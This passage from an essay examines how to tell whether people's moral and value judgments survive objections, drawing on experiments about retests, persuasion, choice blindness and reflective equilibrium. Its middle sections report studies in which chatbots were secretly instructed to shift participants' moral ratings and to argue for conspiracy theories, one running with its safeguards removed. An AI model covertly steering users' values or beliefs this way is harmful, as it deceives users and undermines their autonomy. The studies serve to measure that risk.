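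Retests of moral judgment suggest that some of these people would have changed their choices anyway. The experiment had no group that chose again without reading an argument, but its results allow a rough check. A person can violate the principle with Allais's pattern (the equivalent of gambles 1 and 4) or with the reverse (2 and 3), and a careless answer is about equally likely to produce either. The experiment gave an argument only for Allais's pattern. Of the 87 people who obeyed the principle at first, 31 switched to Allais's pattern and only 2 to the reverse, so the argument probably caused most of the 31 switches.

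The Osnabrück economists conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people switched from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. That comparison ignores how many people read each argument. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's pattern and then read Savage's argument. The 16 who switched were 38% to 48% of that group, while 36% of those who read Allais's argument switched. The two arguments therefore seem about equally persuasive. If more than a third of readers switch after reading either of two opposing arguments, giving up an answer is weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

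### Conflicts with a rule the person has accepted

Nielsen and Rehbeck instead drew the objection from each participant's own earlier answers. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

1. Participants saw a series of rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. One was transitivity, which says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. For each rule they decided, after at least 30 seconds, whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves.
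2. They made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules.
3. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they saw the two side by side. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned. Six of the rules were standard axioms and six were their opposites, such as a rule that whoever chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to find out how many people would accept any rule a researcher showed them.

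On average, participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites 11% of the time. Adopting a rule did not help them follow it. Those who had adopted a standard rule broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for those who had not.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unresolved | 37% | 33% |
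| Kept the rule and changed the choices | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 13% | 35% |
| Changed both, or changed the choices but still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people themselves considered mistakes. They suspect that many conflicts went unresolved because participants were tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where it cost participants a dollar to choose for themselves, the figures were 33% and 65%. An answer can therefore stay the same after a challenge because the person has stopped paying attention.

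Because it included opposite rules, this is one of the few experiments whose endorsements were sorted into sensible and silly beforehand, as a likelihood ratio requires. People still held a standard rule after roughly 85% of its conflicts and an opposite rule after 53% to 65%, depending on how one counts the last row, so the likelihood ratio is between about 1.3 and 1.6. For their first answers, which they gave after half a minute or more of thought, the ratio is nearly 8 (85% against 11%). Those answers therefore separated good rules from bad ones much better than the later confrontation did.

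This comparison makes the first reaction look somewhat better than it should, because the opposite rules are meant to look unappealing. Two plausible values would be much harder to tell apart at first sight. The comparison also assumes that every standard rule is wise, which Allais would have disputed for independence, the rule that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

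Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence rule again online with 500 people. This time 75% adopted the rule and 25% adopted its opposite. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, people dropped the independence rule 24% of the time and its opposite 22% of the time. They changed their choices to fit the rule 31% of the time in both cases. People were about equally likely to keep either rule after a conflict (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so the confrontation didn't help distinguish the rule from its opposite.

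People who did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions, were more likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule than to drop the rule. Those who did better were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their choices to fit the rule made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that fast responders may have felt more strongly about the rule, or that some people use a rule to settle choices they find hard. It is also possible that some of them just deferred to the rule.

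Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people corrected their choices more for a standard rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule says that if you pick an option out of three, you should still pick it when one of the other two disappears. They then tested this second rule in a new online experiment with 451 people and confirmed the original results, though the effects were smaller. They suspect that the remaining rules are too complicated for people to see how they have broken them.

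For two of those remaining rules, the comparison depends on only seven or eight conflicts with the opposite rule, too few to show much either way. For the independence rule, the online experiment provides more than 200, so the lack of a difference there is more convincing. That finding also fits the Osnabrück result, since Allais's choices break this rule.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments of either kind since Gilboa's 2010 proposal. Mongin (2019) draws on experiments that followers of Allais ran in the 1970s to argue that researchers should record people's reflective judgments as well as their choices. He would give special weight to participants whose earlier answers identify them as rational. As with Rawls's competent judges, these earlier answers must not include the participant's verdict on the rule in question.

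### Arguments about right and wrong

In moral cases a researcher usually can't prove that two answers conflict, so the objection has to persuade people on its merits. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) reports a test of whether better arguments persuade more. Participants read a story about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex once, in secret, using contraception. Most readers condemn this at once and find it hard to say why.

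Some participants then read a weak defence of the siblings, that their act added to the love in the world. Others read a stronger one, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which the siblings had ruled out by using contraception. Half of the participants could answer immediately, and the other half had to wait two minutes. The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only among those who had to wait. One would hope for this result if people were reasoning, because if good arguments did no better than bad ones, the test would not be informative about the answers that survived it.

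The result may not be reliable. Herec and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same main title, ran two preregistered replications with Czech students, publishing their analysis plan before they collected the data. Later researchers cite their paper as evidence that intuition, not deliberation, drives moral judgment.

In Paxton and colleagues' other experiment, people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test before reading moral dilemmas were more willing to harm one person for the greater good. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce the 2012 paper, at least one of which concerned this experiment. Kara-Yakoubian's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for one's choices instead made people more sensitive to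 moral norms and no more sensitive to consequences. Reflection does not seem to push everyone toward the same moral theory.

Psychologists at Princeton found that hearing reasons and evidence can change people's moral views, mainly by leading them to rely less on their intuitions. More deliberation was associated with greater confidence in a judgment, but not with changing it. If that is right, someone who thinks hard about an objection and becomes more confident in her endorsement may have no better grounds for it than before.

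An objection can also take the form of a case. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) examines belief in the utilitarian principle that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Participants otherwise endorsed the principle strongly, but they believed it less after considering a dilemma in which nearly everyone judges it wrong to do what would produce the most good. The change lasted for several hours, which is long enough to rule out a momentary reaction. But that is much shorter than the gaps of a week or more in some of the retests, so it doesn't show that anyone's values changed permanently.

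Horne's participants kept their verdict on the case and weakened the principle, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's more often kept the rule and changed their choices. One explanation is that the verdict in Horne's dilemma was very firm, whereas a choice between two similar gambles is easy to give up. Another is that people endorse general statements loosely. Many people agree that all ducks lay eggs, though male ducks do not. Someone who agrees that we should always do the most good may mean that we usually should, in which case the counterexample makes her state her view more exactly without changing it much. Sidgwick found the same thing when he tried to make the maxims of ordinary morality precise.

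People seem much less willing to change position when they have taken a side on a public issue. In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2020) asked 3,001 people about five social and political questions that were less heated than the usual ones. After choosing a side, participants read reasons for it, reasons against it, or both. Most kept their position whichever reasons they read. They also rated the reasons on their own side as better, even when the analysis controlled for their prior knowledge and how new the reasons were to them. Those who kept their position often became more confident in it after reading both sides.

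### What an endorsement has survived

Suppose the woman in the online study hears an objection and still says yes. She may have a good reason for the value, the objection may have been poor, or she may be defending her answer because it is hers.

A poor objection is the easiest of these to detect, because researchers can give different people arguments of different strength, as Paxton and colleagues did. If the strong argument changes no more minds than the weak one, then keeping an answer after hearing it is only weak evidence of endorsement. An objection can also fail because people do not accept its premises. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) re-examined the story of the siblings and found that many readers did not believe its assurance that no harm would follow. Such readers have an ordinary reason to condemn the siblings, and telling them that contraception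 removes the risk does not answer their concern.

Defensiveness is much harder to separate from good judgment, because a person with strong evidence also ought to be hard to move. Suppose an objection should cut the odds that a view is right by two-thirds. Someone who was 95% sure should now be 86% sure and still say yes, while someone who was 60% sure should drop to 33% and switch. So a yes-or-no answer after an objection mostly shows how confident the person was beforehand. A hospice nurse who is 95% sure of a view about dying because of what she has seen, and a neighbour who is 95% sure of it because his party is, will both still say yes.

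A strongly held value is more likely to survive counterarguments, whether or not the value is sound. ISSEP's *Facts Won’t Save Us* describes 2025 research in which people with more extreme political views, on the left or the right, resisted counter-evidence more than moderates did. Knowledge does not remove this resistance. The LSE USAPP blog's *Challenging people’s political views and values* (2017) reports that politically sophisticated people were especially good at thinking of points against information they disagreed with. The title of *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* suggests that partisans also respond less to evidence when the context is hostile.

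One promising way to catch defensiveness is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. In an experiment that UCLA Anderson Review describes, the economist Brian Wheaton and a colleague asked some people what they would think about a political issue if a certain fact were true. Their answers were quite different from the views of a control group, so they seemed open-minded. But people who learned that the fact really was true had the same views as the control group. This gap between hypothetical and actual views came from facts that went against a person's ideology. Other people answered the hypothetical question before learning that the fact was true, and Wheaton says this made it harder for them to justify their original belief.

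The same step would be easy to add to a test of values. Before hearing any objection, the woman could say what facts about the fictional person would convince her that the person had not become wiser. If a later objection supplied those facts and she still said yes, the most likely explanation would be motivated defence. If she changed her answer, she would be following her own standard rather than giving in to the researcher. The method works better for facts than for arguments, because few people can describe in advance an argument they have not heard.

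### Objecting to both answers

Whoever picks the objections can largely determine the result. Suppose 60 out of 100 people answer yes when asked whether the person in the story became wiser, and 40 answer no. Suppose also that any competent objection changes the minds of 30% of the people who hear it, regardless of which side is right. If the researcher challenges only the people who said yes, 18 of them switch and the vote becomes 42 to 58. The researcher could then report that counterarguments turned a majority for yes into a majority for no. If the researcher challenges only those who said no, yes wins by 72 to 28.

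If both groups hear an objection to their own answer, 18 people switch from yes to no and 12 switch from no to yes, so the vote goes from 60–40 to 54–46. The same share of each group kept their answer, so the test gives no reason to prefer either one. If 80% of the yes group had kept their answer but only half of the no group had, that would have been some evidence for yes.

Horne and colleagues' experiment used a moral dilemma that counts against the principle of doing the most good. A researcher could as easily have picked one in which refusing to do the most good seems monstrous, such as letting a city flood to avoid breaking a small promise. That would presumably have strengthened people's belief in the principle, or weakened their belief in its rivals. How far a person's view shifts after one well-chosen case depends partly on the skill of whoever chose it, as it does when a developer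 instructs a chatbot to persuade people.

The order of the objections matters too. A person who reads both sides may give more weight to the one she read last, or may use the first to prepare an answer to the second. Randomising the order balances this effect across the two sides but does not remove it from any individual's answer. The order of the questions can also influence answers, even those of professional philosophers. Nielsen and Rehbeck always asked about the rules before the gambles, and someone who has just adopted a rule may feel bound by it. Reversing the stages for half the participants would have shown how much this contributed to the 47%. Feeling bound by an answer is not a reliable sign that one should keep it, since people will sometimes defend even an answer that a researcher has secretly swapped for their own.

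It is better to put equal effort into the objections to each answer than to require that they be equally strong, because the arguments on the two sides may not be equally good. In the Osnabrück experiment nobody had an argument for the reverse of Allais's pattern, and most people who started with that pattern seem to have abandoned it. Pretesting the objections on people with no view would make them about equally strong, but weakening the better argument to match the worse one would hide what the test is supposed to reveal. Researchers could instead ask committed supporters of each answer to write the strongest case they can against the other. They could also give each participant several objections, so that the result does not depend on one author's talent.

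## Changes of value that last because of persuasion

Suppose an objection changes the woman's answer from yes to no, and a month later she says no again. The delay makes a slip or a passing mood a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether she learned something or someone talked her into it. It could distinguish these only if changes that people make for good reasons outlast changes that others push them into, and some changes of the second kind last at least a week or two.

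### Five minutes with a chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people with an average age of 23 through emails and advertisements at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant judged eight acts that a pilot group had found moderately wrong, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. For each act, participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again.

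For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to move the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot was instructed to make the participant more lenient by raising points such as motives, pressure and the chance to put matters right. If it was below 5, the chatbot was instructed to make the participant stricter by raising points such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of a role. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. For the other four acts, a neutral chatbot running on the same language model discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the 53 participants rated the acts again.

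| Chatbot's task | People | Immorality rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgment stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the judgment more lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talk about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction of the push, both up and down, and stayed there. Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. They may be right, but the evidence is indirect, because a person can know that a chatbot is arguing for something and still find it no more convincing than one that chats about pets.

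The sample is small and young, but the rule that set the direction of the push is a bigger problem. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. High ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise when a researcher asks again, because they were extreme partly by chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The average change in the neutral chats does not automatically correct for it, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out.

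Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither set moved during the five-minute chat, but the pushed ratings did. Over the next two weeks, the high neutral ratings fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the neutral ratings must have closed some of the gap that the chatbot had opened. The best measure of what remained would compare how much the pushed and neutral ratings changed from before the chat to two weeks after it, but they do not report this.

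Neutral ratings fell by 0.17 points overall during the two weeks. The low ones tended to rise, so the high ones probably fell by more than 0.17. The ratings that the chatbot pushed down fell by 0.67 in total, so ordinary drift may account for roughly a quarter or more of the lasting change toward leniency. Memory of the first rating could explain why the drift did not appear after five minutes, and the drift could explain why the effect looked larger at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues describe the apparent increase as strengthening, but the two later ratings did not differ significantly.

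The shift toward strictness was larger, at about 1.5 points, and is harder to explain away. However, it comes from only 26 people, and the check for drift over the two weeks, with about 20 people, was inconclusive. Because the control chat was about pets, it is also unclear whether five minutes of talking about the act would have moderated people's ratings without any persuasion. A third chatbot that discussed the act evenhandedly would have helped to answer this.

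Punishment ratings moved much less. They shifted modestly in the direction of the push right after the chats, but this overall effect had disappeared by the follow-up. People pushed toward strictness did want more punishment two weeks later (4.3, up from 3.2), but those pushed toward leniency did not change significantly at any point. Teng and colleagues argue that their instructions to the chatbot targeted immorality, and that deciding on a punishment is separate from judging an act wrong. Still, someone who had come to see the teacher's act as less wrong would normally want the teacher punished less. The chatbot may have changed people's ratings of immorality without changing much else in their moral outlook.

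### A shift that faded within minutes

A conversation can also change people's values when nobody intends it to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three dilemmas that people had posted online. One poster was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner liked living. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants answered a different set of questions about which values mattered to them.

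Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the 200 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model was instructed to help them think without recommending anything or advocating any value. The other 50 read a fixed text, based on output from the same three models, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

Those who had talked to a model then gave more weight to personal concerns, mainly status and success, relative to concern for others and for tradition. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. The shift faded within minutes, since the whole session took a median of 29 minutes. The gap closed partly because the readers' scores moved gradually toward personal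 concerns throughout, but the model group's scores also fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused some of the shift.

Even a short delay would have shown that this shift was temporary, whereas the one in Hong Kong was still there after two weeks. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so participants might have remembered their earlier conclusions, while Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions. A delay is still useful wherever people talk to a language model shortly before they vote on values, as in moral graph elicitation. It removes priorities that the conversation only briefly brought to mind, but not more lasting changes.

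### Defending an answer one never gave

In both chatbot experiments, people heard relevant considerations, so some of the change may have been learning. Experiments on choice blindness rule this out. The researcher presents people with an answer they did not give as though it were their own, and many don't notice.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. The survey was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of those statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

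Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which were reversals. They missed about half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. Based on their ratings, 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants missed about a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

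Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real attitudes to begin with, because half of the participants were rating the most prominent moral issues in the Swedish news. They argue that if failing to notice a reversal meant that someone had no real attitude, most survey research would be worthless.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether people's attitudes change lastingly when they are shown false versions of their own answers. They asked 140 people, and 232 more in a replication, to mark their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. A tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale and displayed them with two unaltered ones. Half of the participants only confirmed the answers, and the other half also explained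 them. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

People accepted about half of the false answers. Minutes later, they answered on the false side of the scale for 73% of the accepted ones in the first experiment and 67% in the second. A week later, they did so for 41% and 47%. People changed sides on only 11 to 17% of the answers that the tablet had not altered, about as often as participants crossed the midpoint in the weekly retests of moral dilemmas.

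Those figures overstate the effect somewhat, because people tended to accept false answers where they had been less confident, and they might have changed their minds on those anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the tablet chose which to alter at random. By that measure, the false feedback moved people by 12 to 13 points within minutes, and 5 to 7 points of that remained a week later.

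Nobody had given the participants an argument for the false answer, so they could not have learned anything about the issue. They supplied the arguments themselves, which increased the shift by about 10 points among those who accepted the false answer. Asking people to justify a value before testing it again may therefore strengthen whatever answer they believe they gave.

*How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a report by the choice-blindness researchers to their Swedish funder, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, argues that the persistence of these changes answers the common criticism that attitudes in such experiments are so shallow as to be more or less random. The persistence counts against randomness, because random answers would not lean toward the false side a week later. It doesn't show that the original attitudes were strongly held, since weakly held attitudes may be the easiest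 to replace.

### Arguing the same material from opposite sides

If people can move in either direction and stay there, it helps to compare where similar people end up after hearing opposite sides. A researcher could give everyone the same facts about a case and then randomly assign half of them to an advocate for yes and half to an advocate for no. A third group would study the facts without an advocate. After a delay, everyone would answer again. If *Y*, *N* and *C* are the average answers of the three groups, then

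$$\text{gap} = Y - N, \qquad \text{common shift} = \frac{Y+N}{2} - C$$

The gap between the two groups measures how much a person's answer depends on which advocate they met, since both groups had the same facts. The common shift is the change that both groups share. If people are learning from a good discussion, the gap should be small, and any common shift should be toward the better answer.

In the Hong Kong experiment, a participant's own rating determined which way the chatbot pushed, so the experiment was not a test of this kind. It would have been one if the direction had been chosen at random for every act.

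In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on factual beliefs. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at about 55 on average. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The study had no control group because earlier work with this method had found almost no change among people who talked about something else. The common shift reported below is therefore measured from the starting ratings.

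| Version of the chatbot | Rise after arguing for | Fall after arguing against | Gap | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 25.7 | +0.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 | −0.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 15.5 | −3.2 |

In the first two versions, people's average belief moved about as far toward a mostly false claim as away from it. But large shifts were more often toward the truth in the first version, where 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate claims reduced the gap by more than a third and shifted the average toward the correct answer. Participants' own opinion of the arguments would have been misleading, since in the first two versions they rated the case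 for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the case against it.

A small gap is informative only if people changed their views, because stubborn participants or two unpersuasive advocates would also produce a gap near zero. The test also can't detect a bias that both advocates share. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved Rahman's participants toward personal concerns, so if one of these models argued both sides, its bias could contribute to the common shift and be mistaken for learning. Using advocates with different backgrounds would reduce this risk. Even a well-run test's results apply to the group and the question, so they can't establish whether one particular woman learned something.

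### When persuasion is learning

Someone might object that persuasion by good reasons is simply learning. When a doctor tries to persuade a patient to stop smoking by explaining what it does to his lungs, the patient learns from the explanation. On this view, good reasons ought to produce lasting changes.

The objection is right that a speaker's wish to persuade doesn't make the change suspect. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot that its main aim was to make the rating "more justified and more reflective", and the considerations on its list were fair. For example, a manager who promotes a relative may have been under pressure, and the promotion may harm the staff he passed over. But the participant's starting rating determined which considerations she was likely to hear. If she had rated the act 4 instead of 6, the chatbot would have argued the other way, whereas the doctor would tell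 every patient the same thing about smoking, whatever the patient thought beforehand.

Accuracy alone doesn't solve this problem. Even when instructed to use accurate claims, Costello's chatbot raised belief in conspiracy theories that were mostly false, probably in part by selecting which true facts to mention. Fact-checking helps even less with values, because people often disagree about how much weight a true consideration deserves.

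Checking whether the change spreads to related judgments does not help much either. The weak results for punishment give some reason to doubt that Teng's participants had learned much, but false beliefs can spread too, since people who heard the case for one conspiracy theory also came to believe more in others. The ability to give reasons is no better as a sign, because people readily made up reasons for answers they never gave.

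A more informative test is to tell people how the change came about, give them what the advocate left out, and ask again. Costello and colleagues told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The drop suggests that much of the earlier rise depended on the false claims. Belief may have ended below its starting point because people had learned how weak the theory was, or because the most recent advocate had again persuaded them.

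The same step would test whether the woman's new answer is her own. A researcher could tell her that the chatbot had been set to argue against her first answer, show her the case it would have made if she had first given the opposite answer, and then ask the question again. The choice-blindness results suggest doing this before asking her to explain her new answer.

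## Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

The tests so far need another person, such as a researcher who repeats the question or an advocate who objects to the answer. A person can also test her own judgments against each other. Moral philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, and Knight describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The name also refers to the state the method should lead to, in which someone has adjusted her particular judgments and general principles until they fit together.

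The idea of reflective equilibrium came from logic. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. His answer, as Stich and Nisbett (1980) describe it in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, was that people justify a rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences they accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows their rules. When a rule and an inference clash, people change whichever they are more willing to give up. Goodman granted that this looks circular but thought the circle harmless, because this agreement is all the justification that rules and inferences need. Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave it its name.

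For one person and one moral question, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Gather considered judgments about cases, leaving out any made in fear, in ignorance or for gain.
2. Propose a principle that accounts for them, meaning one from which they would follow.
3. Look for conflicts, where the principle gives a verdict that she rejects.
4. Settle each conflict by giving up the judgment or amending the principle.
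5. Bring in rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters such as human psychology or the purpose of morality.
6. Repeat until nothing calls for a change.

Someone who skips the fifth step and allows only small corrections to her judgments reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium, which mostly makes her existing views more consistent. Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher Norman Daniels worked out in detail in 1979.

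### Three judgments about lying to the sick

Suppose a man holds three judgments. The first is that a doctor does wrong if she tells a lucid patient that a scan is clear when it shows cancer. The second is that care-home staff do nothing wrong when they tell a resident with advanced dementia, who asks for his dead wife every evening, that she will be along later. The third is that his own family did nothing wrong when they falsely told his lucid grandmother that her last illness was an ulcer. He proposes the principle that we should never deceive people about their own lives.

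In the first round, he finds that, under the principle, both the staff and his family acted wrongly. He considers his family first. His grandmother asked twice what was wrong with her, and she had a brother abroad whom she would have wanted to see. He was never quite sure about the lie, which also spared the family a hard conversation. So he keeps the principle and gives up his judgment about his family.

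In the second round, the principle still implies that the staff acted wrongly, but this time the man keeps his judgment that they did not. If they told the resident the truth, he would grieve every evening as if for the first time and forget it by morning. So the man amends the principle to say that one should never deceive people about their own lives when they could use the truth to decide how to live them. Under the amended principle, the doctor and the family acted wrongly and the staff did not. The man is now in equilibrium with respect to these three cases.

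The new principle also applies to cases he had never considered. For example, a woman who has an hour to live after a car crash asks whether her son survived, and he did not. She has no decisions left to make, so the principle permits lying to her. If the man can't accept this, he needs a third round.

### What background theories add

The man might defend his principle with a theory that deception is wrong because it takes away people's control over their own lives. If his only reason for believing the theory is his verdict on the doctor, he has counted that verdict twice. Daniels therefore required background theories to have some support from other judgments. The man could find it in his views about consent to surgery, or about contracts signed on false information.

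A background theory can also discredit a judgment. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Peter Singer suggests that evolution left people with a strong aversion to killing at close quarters, the only way of killing available for most of human history, and that whether a killing happens at close quarters has no moral significance. He concludes that moral theory should not rely on such judgments. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a person convinced by Singer can add his theory to her background theories and drop the judgments it discredits.

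But if every criticism of the method can become another consideration within it, the method is close to vacuous, as Singer complained. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but points out that the method still forbids declaring in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another doesn't count.

Scanlon's answer leaves a practical difficulty in using reflective equilibrium to test endorsements. Ideally a person would consider every plausible principle and every argument about it, but Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and in practice she considers only a few. Her report that she has reached equilibrium therefore means little without a list of the principles and arguments she considered.

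### A model in numbers

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into a computer program. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with the logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as principles. The program scores every combination of commitments and theory:

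$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F$$

The α's are weights that add up to 1. Each of the three measures equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a different kind of shortfall:

- For account (*A*), which measures how well the theory and the commitments match, the person loses 1 point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she has not accepted. *x* is the total divided by the number of sentences, not counting negations.
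- For systematicity (*S*), *x* is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. A single principle with many consequences scores best.
- For faithfulness (*F*), she loses 1 point for each of her original commitments that she has dropped or reversed, and *x* is again the total divided by the number of sentences. New commitments cost nothing.

The program then holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. Next it holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. The process always stops because the score never falls and the list is finite.

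One example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. A person starts out committed only to those four claims and to sentence 7, which sentence 1 does not imply. If she adopts sentence 1 as her principle, she has three options for sentence 7. The scores below follow from the published formulas.

| What she does with sentence 7 | What it costs her | Score with the published weights (*A* 0.35, *S* 0.55, *F* 0.10) | Score with the weights of *S* and *F* swapped |
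|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it up | Faithfulness | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Keeps it without a principle behind it | Account | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Makes it a second principle | Systematicity | 0.989 | 0.998 |

Beisbart and colleagues report that she gives up sentence 7 with the published weights. She keeps it if faithfulness counts for more than simplicity. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and on this model whether that is true depends on the weights. Most philosophers who recommend the method have not said what the weights should be.

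Beisbart and colleagues also tried 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95% of the runs, the process stopped at the highest score available from that starting point. In 75% of those, the theory implied exactly what the person accepted. When they instead varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%. So alternating between adjusting the commitments and adjusting the theory is a fairly reliable way to find the best fit, at least with seven sentences.

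The score measures only fit, however, not whether a sentence is true or how sure the person is of it. Beisbart and colleagues say the model could easily include degrees of confidence, which they left out to keep it simple.

### Whether people end up in the same place

In another of their examples, one person can reach either of two outcomes. She begins with sentences 3 to 7, some of which fit sentence 1 while others fit its rival, sentence 2. The two theories score equally well, so a random tie-break decides between them. She ends up denying either sentence 6 or sentence 4, although she accepted both at the start.

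Later simulations with the same model, now with most of the weight on account, compared pairs of imaginary people who thought about the same seven sentences from different random starting points. Just over half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one complete fit between theory and commitments, and about three-quarters of those led to only one. When both people in a pair had a single end state, they reached the same one 27% of the time. The share of pairs with logically compatible commitments rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

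So the procedure brought people closer together, but most of them still did not agree. It also ruled out many positions. In a separate set of runs that tried every possible starting point, 870 starting points typically led to only 22 end states. But in all 30 versions of the topic, every sentence appeared in some end states and its negation in others.

Real people's starting positions agree much more than random ones do, which should help them converge. But people also think about far more than seven sentences, which leaves more room to diverge. Using a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a few equilibria, even though each member was guaranteed to reach one.

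The order in which a person takes up conflicts can also determine which views he ends up with. Suppose the man had begun with the care home instead of his family. He might have amended his principle to say that one may deceive people when the truth would only cause them pain. That principle would not have conflicted with his judgment about his grandmother, because she was dying, nobody could cure her, and the family could say that the truth would only have hurt her. He would have kept the judgment that he gave up in the first version, and felt just as settled.

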